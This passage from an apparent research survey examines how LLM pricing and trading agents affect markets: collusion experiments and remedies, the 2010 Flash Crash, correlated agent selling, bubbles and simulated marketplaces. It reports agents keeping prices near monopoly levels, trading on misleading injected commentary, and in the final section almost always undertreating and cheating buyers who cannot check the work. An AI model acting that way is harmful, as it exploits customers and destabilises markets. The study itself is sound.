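| 2 | $147 | $193 | $180 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $137 | $200 | $200 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $133 | $205 | $163 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $131 | $210 | $151 | 3% | 15% | never |

Keppo and colleagues compared prices in every market with the two-seller competitive price of $147, which makes the larger markets look more competitive than they were. The five-seller price is also a low estimate, because it is an average of only the lowest price in each market's final period.

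Neither version of the increase follows a trend that a forecaster could have inferred from the two-seller markets. A forecast that prices would always be 22% above the competitive level gives $168 with three sellers, $163 with four and $160 with five. It is right for four sellers, but $32 too low for three and about $9 too high for five. A forecaster who had also seen the three-seller markets might have done worse, since prices rose when the third seller joined. Keppo and colleagues see the results as broadly consistent with the classical view that collusion gets harder as competitors are added. The time the markets took to settle fits that view, but the price with three sellers, which was exactly the monopoly price, does not.

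### Unequal pairs

Keppo and colleagues also gave the two sellers different instructions or information. In one condition, one seller was short-sighted, with a discount factor of zero. In another, only one seller could see its rival's past prices. They repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek agents | GPT-5-mini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $180 (+22%) | $231 (+57%) |
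| One patient, one short-sighted | $162 (+10%) | $200 (+36%) |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | $158 (+7%) | $209 (+42%) |
| Both short-sighted | $147 (0%) | $105 (−29%) |

Differences between the sellers lowered prices with both models, but the price levels differed between the models. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged so far above the monopoly price that each would have earned about $23,900 per 1,000 potential customers, only slightly more than the $22,300 available under competition. Two short-sighted ones charged slightly more than the televisions cost. When told to ignore the future, agents running one model charged the textbook equilibrium price, while agents running the other charged $42 less.

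Fish and colleagues' third prompt, which said only that earlier profit is better, also had a much smaller effect on their agents than this instruction had on DeepSeek agents. The models differ, but a discount factor of exactly zero is also less open to interpretation.

When a patient DeepSeek agent faced a trained Q-learning program, the two never settled. The agent tried to hold a stable price, but the program kept jumping between prices. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still learning. When the DeepSeek model instead faced a version less than half its size, prices ended 21% above the competitive level. The larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one gradually followed, although this took more than twice as long as with two equal models.

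### What standard algorithms do in a harsher market

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a television market in which customers always buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. Prices are scaled so that each television costs the seller $100, and customers will pay up to $360. With two sellers and prices in steps of $13, any shared price from $100 to $126 is a Nash equilibrium.

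Bichler and colleagues first held a tournament among seven standard learning algorithms. Each algorithm played itself and each of the others for ten million periods, with ten runs per pairing. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended in the competitive range. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that always picks the option with the most optimistic estimate, which kept prices near $342 when it played itself.

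Prices often took a long time to become competitive. Some of the algorithms use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned, and two of these needed at most 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods, which is almost six years if stores change prices every five minutes. A forecast of competitive prices could therefore correctly predict where prices settle but be wrong about what customers pay for years before then.

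### How a store connects the model

Bichler and colleagues then ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the same market in different setups. A full-history agent saw both sellers' prices for each of the last 100 periods and set a new price every period. A summary agent saw only a table of its own average sales and profits at each price. It assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and a program drew prices at random with these probabilities until the next query, 25 or 50 periods later.

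With pairs of full-history agents, prices stayed high and customers got only 15% of the possible gains from trade, which corresponds to an average selling price of about $321. With pairs of summary agents, customers got 95%, which corresponds to about $113. Both kinds of agent used the same underlying model, and the summary agents queried every 50 periods also had a prompt that stressed profit, so neither the model nor the stress on profit explains the difference.

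Bichler and colleagues returned to Calvano and colleagues' market to find out which part of the connection mattered. They changed one part at a time and ran each version five times. Agents that saw the full history charged about the monopoly price of $193, whether they gave a single price or a set of probabilities. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the raw history with a summary lowered the price about halfway to the competitive level. Combining both changes with probabilities and a 50-period interval lowered it to about $153. The information the agent receives therefore appears to affect the price more than the form of its answer does. The effect of the interval is harder to judge because it changed along with other parts.

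Summary agents also did well against slower algorithms. Over 2,000 periods, they earned 71% to 72% of the total profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, usually by charging slightly less. A store could therefore have a good reason to adopt an LLM agent even if it didn't expect to charge high prices. Full-history agents were less reliable. One standard algorithm kept its price just below a full-history agent's and took 71% of the profit.

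The summary agents were so predictable that Bichler and colleagues could replace them with a simple rule that mostly repeats its recent prices, favours those that have been profitable, and rarely tries much higher ones. The rule came closer to the agent's final price than each alternative did in at least 48 of 70 simulated games. It did not describe full-history agents, which were much more likely to discuss in their notes how the rival would respond.

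### One seller holds the price and the other undercuts it

When Bichler and colleagues paired differently connected agents, a full-history agent and a summary agent that updated every period, the price did not simply fall between the two levels. In a run where both could see the other's prices, the full-history agent charged the maximum of $360 in each of the last 100 periods. In two thirds of those periods, the summary agent also charged $360 and the two split the customers. In the rest, it charged $347 and took them all. The summary agent therefore earned about two thirds of the profit, while customers paid almost the monopoly price.

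In another run, the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, and a cycle developed:

1. The full-history agent set a high price.
2. The summary agent, which knew only that it was still selling, moved its own price up but stayed below its rival.
3. After losing its customers for a while, the full-history agent briefly cut its price below the summary agent's to win them back.
4. It then returned to a high price, and the cycle began again.

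Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". The selling price averaged about $260, and the summary agent earned 71% of the profit. The cycle lasts as long as the first agent keeps raising its price after being undercut, and it requires no agreement or credible threat. Hiding rival prices had lowered prices between two similar agents, but here it left prices far above the competitive range.

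Larger markets were no easier to predict. With three full-history agents, prices went through similar cycles and again averaged about $260, but with four they settled at $360. Three-seller markets that mixed the two types ended with prices of $112 to $118. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed or larger markets only once, so it is unknown how often these outcomes would occur.

### What a forecaster needs to know

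In addition to the language model the sellers use, a forecaster needs to know each seller's prompt, the information it receives, how often it updates its price, what its rivals are, and how many it has. These factors interact, so measuring the effect of each one separately is not enough.

Testing every combination would soon become impractical. With four models, three prompts, three information settings and two update intervals, a store could set up its agent in 72 ways, and two stores could form 2,628 pairs. Keppo and colleagues' 100 runs took 2,235 hours of computing. At that rate, ten runs of every pair would take one machine about 67 years. It makes more sense to find out how the sellers in a market have set up their agents and simulate that market, or to sample likely combinations if the details are secret.

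### Whether variety protects customers

Much of the evidence for high prices comes from tests of a few identical agents in a simple market. Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion is fragile because real sellers differ in their goals, data and algorithms. Their DeepSeek results support this, as does the finding that margins at German petrol stations rose only where all local stations had adopted pricing software.

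Lee tested whether variety in the models themselves has the same effect. Each market had four sellers. Lee used inexpensive models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each model allowed, and ran every model against copies of itself, every pair of models with two sellers each, and all four models together. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods.

When all four sellers used the same model, those using Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain in profit over competition, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none of the gain, but their customers did not benefit because prices drifted above the monopoly level.

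Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the average of the single-model markets for the same models, because Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them highest. Those that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did. A forecaster who knew only the single-model results would have expected Claude to raise prices the most.

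Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, so the seller that kept prices high did not gain the most from them. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Variety among sellers therefore seems to lower prices when they have different goals, information or kinds of algorithm, but not reliably when they only use language models from different companies. Even the more effective differences left GPT-5-mini's prices above the monopoly level. None of these experiments included stock shortages, new products or customers who compare only a few shops, any of which could make high prices easier or harder to maintain.

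### Remedies

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' comparison of prompts. The profitability prompt again led to higher prices ($173 against $140), but this time $140 was below the competitive price. Garra then tried three remedies, with seven runs each. The table gives the results for the profitability prompt. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

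| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $173 | $147 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | $158 | $147 | 0.24 |
| Deduction for expected damages | $151 | $147 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | $133 | $138 | −0.37 |

The deduction imitates the damages that a cartel might have to pay if caught. In each period, a program subtracts φX from the seller's profit, where X is the amount the seller has overcharged so far and φ is a probability of detection that rises with the market price. If a seller has overcharged by $10,000 and φ is 5%, it loses $500. The agents did not know the formula and saw only that high prices had become less profitable. A real authority would first have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate.

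The third seller had the largest effect, even though its prices centred on the old competitive price of $147 and so were not especially low. But this remedy requires a real business willing to set prices at random. Any additional competitor would also have produced part of this effect.

Evidence is mixed on whether instructions in the prompt reduce collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price charged by two patient sellers fell from $231 to $104. But according to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while an external enforcement mechanism did. Stores would also have little reason to include an instruction that lowers their profits, and an authority would find it hard to check whether they had included it.

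Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of every rival's latest price. Limiting the data in this way lowered prices between two similar agents. However, the price cycle that arose when a rival's price was hidden shows that the approach may not work if one seller gets the full data elsewhere.

An authority could also require developers to test their agents before stores use them, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes. The tests would have to use realistic prompts and data, and vary the kind and number of rivals. An agent that passed against copies of itself could still help keep prices high in another market, as the summary agents did when they competed with a full-history seller.

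## Estimating the risk that automated traders move together and crash a market

Trading agents can do their worst damage within minutes. If many of them sell at once, the price falls, which may lead others to sell too. To estimate the risk, a forecaster needs to know how each trader responds to a falling price, how many will respond at the same moment, and how much selling the market can absorb before buyers run out. The Flash Crash of 2010 is the best-documented example of how these factors combine, though it happened long before LLM agents existed.

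### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length from the official report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The report describes the main events below.

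| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' remaining orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds, and the price steadies and then rises |
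| 2:40 to 3:00 | In over 300 individual shares and funds, more than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The E-mini's lowest price was 1,056, according to CME Group, the exchange's operator. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

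The selling program's target was 9% of the contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This was an unusual weakness, because if trading doubled from 30,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program would raise its sales from 2,700 to 5,400 even if nobody wanted to own more contracts.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. Once they held as much as they wanted, they began reselling contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that these firms traded about 140,000 contracts, or 33% of the volume. In one 14-second period, they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This rapid resale increased trading volume, which the selling program counted as market activity, so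 it sold faster.

### Traders that behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They used the earlier days to identify 16 high-frequency traders, which accounted for about a third of all trading, and a larger group of slower market makers. Both groups bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small. The researchers then tested whether the second-by-second relationship between each group's holdings and the price changed during the crash.

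The high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. They still tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell, and they still brought their holdings back towards zero. The market makers' pattern did change. These results cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whether the high-frequency traders withdrew offers that nobody had yet accepted.

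A developer who had tested one of these programs on 5 May could therefore have predicted its trades on 6 May fairly well and still had no warning of a crash. The danger came from how few contracts the traders would hold in total. High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never more than 1,500. While prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, roughly six times the two groups' combined limit. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time, which would have spread the fall to the stock market.

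The two groups' limits were also visible on the earlier days. A forecaster could have measured how much each trader was willing to hold and compared the total with the size of a large sale. Tests of single traders can help forecast a crash only if they measure something the forecaster can add up across traders.

### Disputes about the cause

Some of those involved rejected the idea that one sale caused the crash. The seller was widely reported to be the asset manager Waddell & Reed. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume and were not disruptive. The regulators put the seller's share at about 9% of trading in the hour they were investigating. These figures are compatible because a sale can be a small share of a day's trading but a much larger share of one hour's.

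Kirilenko and colleagues list several other accounts of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting the other. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders that demanded an immediate sale, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders did. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", since buyers were already hard to find when the sale began.

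If Chilton is right, a forecast based only on the size of the sale would predict crashes too often, because the same sale might do little harm on a calmer day. The forecaster also has to estimate how often a large sale and a shortage of buyers will coincide.

### Counting independent traders

The traders of 2010 ran programs from many different firms. LLM agents may be more alike, because many run on the same few models. The effective number of independent agents, N_eff, measures the effect of this similarity. It is the number of independent agents whose average decision would vary as much as the average decision of the actual, correlated agents.

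Suppose that N agents make errors with the same variance, σ², and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. For N_eff unrelated agents, it would be σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

N_eff falls from N when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, it approaches 1/ρ as N grows, so a million agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent ones.

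*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that ten LLM forecasters can be equivalent to as few as 1.4 independent ones. The agents all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. They could see each answer's market price, which rose as agents bet on it. The table gives the correlations and what they imply.

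| Agents | Correlation of errors | N_eff of ten agents | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Llama in one market | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Copies of one model, average of four models | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Agents on different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Begin and colleagues also ran markets with 5 to 40 Llama agents, and N_eff stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. The markets were no more accurate than a single agent, which was right 70% of the time. Copying can't explain most of the correlation, because the agents in the last two rows answered separately, without a market.

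Preference training, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, seems to be part of the explanation. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%, so it made the agents more alike as well as more accurate.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.96, among the trading calls of three LLMs. At that correlation, the three are equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if they had been independent.

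These correlations depend on the questions as well as the agents. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. Two copies of it will have a correlation of 1, although neither has influenced the other. If each copy had the same chance of error on every question, the correlation would be zero. Begin and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures. To forecast a crash, it would be better to measure the correlation in situations where one might start, such as after bad news or a sudden fall in prices.

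### From correlation to a crash

Even a weak correlation between agents' trades can greatly affect a market's price, because the price responds to the total of all orders. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share, with equal probability. If they choose independently, purchases and sales typically differ by about 32 shares. If each pair of agents' choices has a correlation of 0.1, the difference is typically about 320 shares.

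But the correlation alone does not give the probability of a crash. Here are two ways in which the 1,000 agents could have a correlation of 0.1:

- On nine days out of ten, they choose independently. On the tenth, they all do the same thing, which is equally likely to be buying or selling.
- Every day, some shared influence gives each agent either a 66% or a 34% chance of selling.

In the first case, all 1,000 agents sell on one day in 20. In the second, the number selling almost never exceeds 720. N_eff is the same in both cases, but a market that could absorb 800 sales would crash about once a month in the first and practically never in the second. The forecaster therefore needs the whole distribution of how many agents sell on the same day, especially the probability that very many do.

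### When agents read the same commentary

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how similar LLM traders are and how this affects a market. They first asked seven models to trade in 64 situations. From each model's trades, they removed the part that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its fundamental value (what the asset is really worth). They then measured how closely what remained moved together across models.

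Ross and colleagues found that more capable models acted more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. Averaging across models, however many, could reduce the variance from 0.021 for a single model to no lower than 0.010, about what averaging two independent models would achieve. The trend with capability is less certain than 21 pairs of models would suggest, because those pairs came from only seven models.

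Next, they simulated a market for one asset, whose fundamental value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later dropped to $90. LLM agents, which saw an estimate of this value, traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. As LLM agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the value more closely. When all traders were LLM agents, the average error was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. Acting alike helped here because the agents were all correcting the same mispricing.

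Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. This time, the error grew as LLM agents replaced random traders, reaching five to seven times the level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, moved the price in the right direction with only 42% of its trades, compared with 100% under neutral commentary.

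This is good evidence that agents can stabilise a market with accurate information and destabilise it with misleading information. It is weaker evidence that more capable models make markets riskier, because Ross and colleagues measured the trend with capability outside the market and never put different models into the market together. The comments also contained instructions, so part of the effect may come from agents following them. The simulation divided the total order by the number of agents before moving the price, so it could not show how many agents would cause a crash.

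### Price bubbles without any false news

A market can also go wrong when its traders receive no misleading information. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment in which six people forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. They replaced the people with agents running on 15 different language models. In each period, the price was

p = (average forecast + 3)/1.05,

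where 3 is the average dividend and the interest rate is 5%. The fundamental value is 60, since an average forecast of 60 gives a price of exactly 60.

High forecasts are partly self-fulfilling because they raise the price. If all six agents forecast 100, the price is about 98. If they then keep forecasting the last price they saw, the price drifts slowly back to 60. But if they expect a recent rise to continue and forecast 120, the price climbs to 117, which seems to confirm the trend.

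Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods. The program capped forecasts at 1,000, so the price could not exceed about 955. This limited their measure of peak overpricing to about (955 − 60)/60 = 14.9.

When all six agents ran on the same model, behavior varied widely depending on the model. Some less capable models formed no bubbles, though their forecasts did not fit economists' standard model of rational traders. Other models formed bubbles much like those of the human participants, and some frontier models settled near 60.

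Markets with a mixture of models were harder to predict than markets with a single model. With the same mixture, the price could settle near 60 in one run and bubble repeatedly in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents ran on models that produced bubbles in single-model markets. Frontier models that kept the price near 60 when trading only with copies of themselves began following trends when other agents did.

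This happened because an agent earned more the closer its forecast was to the actual price, and nothing if it was off by more than seven. If the other five agents kept the price near 200, an agent that kept forecasting 60 would earn nothing. Following the trend earned the agent more but could make the market more volatile. A developer who tested such a model only against copies of itself would wrongly conclude that it keeps prices stable, much as single-model tests were misleading about Claude's pricing.

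Earlier experiments were more reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people. However, most of its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents made errors that correlated with their own forecasts, which a rational forecaster would have noticed and corrected. A lack of bubbles therefore doesn't prove that agents understand what an asset is worth.

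### How many agents it takes

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, came closest to forecasting a crash from measurements of single agents. They recorded how often three models (GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) bought or sold in various situations. They then simulated an hour of trading in a $100 share, using surrogate agents based on these records. Each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and bought more the further it fell.

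Ten minutes into the hour, a false report that the company was under investigation reached most of the agents. Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the results were:

| Number of agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The other two models gave similar results. The tipping point was therefore between 150 and 200 agents.

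A simple calculation would have greatly overestimated the number of agents needed for a crash. The other traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If 200 agents spread their sales evenly over four minutes, they would sell about 230 shares per second and lower the price by only $3, so a 5% fall would need about 340 agents. In the simulation, half as many were enough, because several large orders sometimes arrived close together and each sale moved the price further when the market was already volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed the effect of volatility, or split each agent's sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash.

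The agents could also worsen a fall they had not started. A large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, but by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell when they were losing money. Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to price changes alone. Testing one agent of each kind would show this difference, as long as the test included falling prices and a losing position.

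To check the method, Wang and Saxena also let Luna make each agent's decisions live after the false report. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, exactly as often as with the recorded responses. Measurements of single agents can therefore predict a crash in a known market, although the number of agents needed depends heavily on that market:

- In markets two to ten times as deep, the number needed rose roughly in proportion.
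- When agents made decisions at widely different intervals, 400 of them caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.
- When the prompts described five types of investor, such as a retiree and a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs, but 400 did so in every run.
- Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the false report, because all three sold.

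Differences in timing and goals thus raised the tipping point but did not remove it. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents were enough to crash a market five times as deep. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents, though these accounts would rarely all hold the same share. Nobody can yet check such forecasts closely against live trading, because no study records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

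### Why other agents herded less than people

Experiments by Federal Reserve economists seem to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee gave LLM agents a classic test of herding, in which traders take turns to buy or sell. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The agents relied on their own clues more than people had and followed the crowd less. They did herd when following others was profitable and their instructions guided them towards maximising profit.

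The studies differ mainly in where the agents got their information. Hansen and Lee's agents had separate clues, while those of Ross and colleagues and of Wang and Saxena read the same text. If agents ignore one another and each reads a different clue, some will buy and others will sell. If they all read the same false report, they will all sell. An agent that ignores the crowd can therefore be safe when agents have separate information but dangerous when they share it.

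What the agents are rewarded for may also matter. A trader in the herding test does well by judging what the asset is worth, while an agent in Saxena and colleagues' market does well by predicting the price that the other agents will set. The second agent therefore has a reason to follow a trend even when it contradicts its own estimate of the asset's value. The experiments also used different models, and Saxena and colleagues' results show that the choice of model alone can determine whether a bubble forms.

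A forecaster can separate these effects by running three tests on copies of the same agent. In the first, each copy gets different news. In the second, all copies get the same news. In the third, they see other traders' actions but no news. Copies that trade independently only in the first test could still contribute to a crash, because real traders often read the same headlines.

### What trading halts change

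In 2010, the E-mini began to recover after a five-second trading pause. During the pause, traders could place or cancel orders but no trades took place, so the rapid resale stopped and buyers had time to return. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single case cannot show what would have happened without it. The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares continued to fall after it ended.

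US exchanges now also pause trading in individual shares. Wang and Saxena simulated this rule, under which the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. They compared the rule with two safeguards a broker could apply to the agents. The table gives the average size of the deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

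| Safeguard | After the false report | After the large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pauses trading in the share | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Each agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Without any agents, the falls would have been 0.1% and 9.2%. The exchange's pause never started after the false report, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. The freeze worked better because it responded to a much smaller fall within one minute and did not wait for a language model to decide. But it also caused false alarms, halting 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times in an hour without any shock, because their own trades moved the price.

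Many investors protect themselves with a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount, but these orders can endanger the market. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at 3% instead of a rule to stop trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales triggered the next. The stop-loss would have appeared to work in a test on a single agent, since one agent's sale barely moves the price.

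These simulations probably make recovery look too easy. Their other traders always buy when the price is low, whereas in 2010 buyers almost disappeared. To predict whether a pause will work, a forecaster should therefore also simulate markets in which some buyers leave and do not return when trading resumes.

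## Simulating whole economies, marketplaces and negotiations

The crash simulations covered an hour of trading in one share. Agent-based computational economics applies the same method to whole markets and countries. The researcher writes rules for each household, firm or trader, lets them interact period by period, and calculates aggregates such as output or average prices. The program doesn't force the market into equilibrium, so the method can also describe an economy that never reaches one. But every result depends on the rules the researcher chose.

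### Economies of programmed agents

*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1997) describes an early example, the Santa Fe artificial stock market. A single setting determined whether trading was calm or speculative. Each simulated trader had about 100 forecasting rules, such as expecting a rise whenever the price was above its recent average, and relied on those that had been most accurate. From time to time, the program replaced each trader's worst rules with altered or combined versions of better ones.

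When traders revised their rules about once every 1,000 periods, the price stayed close to what rational traders would pay. Revising them about every 250 periods led traders to rely on past price movements, and trading volume rose and bubbles and crashes appeared. With less time between revisions, a trend-following rule could survive because it had been lucky for a short time. Once enough traders had such rules, their buying pushed the price further along the trend, which made the rules accurate. To predict which kind of market would appear, a forecaster would have needed to know how often the traders revised their rules.

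*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presents the first agent-based model to compete with standard models in forecasting a national economy. The standard models included a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables, and a model that derives the economy's path from households and firms that plan ahead optimally. The agent-based model simulates Austria with millions of agents, starting from conditions set using national accounts, census data and business records. The agents form expectations by simply extrapolating from past data.

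The agent-based model forecast about as well as these alternatives, so simulating millions of agents adds little if the goal is only to predict next year's growth rate. The simulation is more useful for questions about particular industries or unusual events. For example, Poledna and colleagues used theirs to forecast the effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdowns.

### Shopping assistants in a marketplace

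With LLM agents, the researcher writes a prompt instead of a rule and cannot be sure how the agents will act on it. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market at Microsoft in which some LLM agents shop for customers and others respond on behalf of businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, writes to some of them, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

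Each customer wants up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' average total price, and any other purchase is worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and items that cost $20 in total on average. Paying $18 at a restaurant that offers all of these gives the customer a gain of $22, while paying $15 at one without outdoor seating gives a loss of $15. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

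When the program gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when assistants had to write their own search queries and read pages of ten results. Even so, the leading models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring the extras.

Longer lists of results made the assistants' choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its outcomes.

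The assistants also had a strong bias towards early offers, accepting the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. But the leading models had almost no bias towards businesses at the top of the search results, so a developer who tested one with a list of options would have concluded that order does not matter. A better test would present offers one after another, which requires only one assistant and a few scripted sellers.

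Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses may respond by competing on speed instead of price or quality. This is plausible, but the experiment could not show it because the simulated businesses did not adapt. Accepting the first offer harms the customer only when a later one would have been better, which probably happens more often when an assistant has contacted many unsuitable businesses.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

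A mechanic may know that a car needs only a cheap repair and still charge for an expensive one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated this kind of market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the sellers know which. A full treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a basic one costs 2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

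A seller can cheat by giving the basic treatment for a big problem (undertreatment) or by charging for a full treatment after giving a basic one (overcharging). When the market lasted one round and had no rules against cheating, buyers facing sellers with the default prompt never bought anything. When it lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and buyers entered the market 77% of the time. Testing each agent on a single decision would therefore have led to a forecast of no trade.

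Erlei and Meub compared the 16-round markets with a 2011 experiment in which people played the same game. The table covers markets where buyers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next. The agents' results are averages over 15 markets.

| Sellers | Buyers who enter | Customers per active seller | Average price paid | Big problems undertreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 1.5 | 5.35 | 73% |
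| Agents, no stated goal | 77% | 3.0 | 4.66 | almost 100% |
| Agents told to maximise their own payoff | 67% | 3.2 | 3.95 | 100% |
| Agents told to care only about fairness | 100% | 3.9 | 4.37 | 2% |

The agents' markets had lower prices than the human ones, and most buyers went to the same seller. This would happen if buyers running on one model saw the same prices and picked the lowest. Cheating among the agents was either nearly universal or very rare, depending on one sentence in the sellers' prompt, while among people it was common but not universal.

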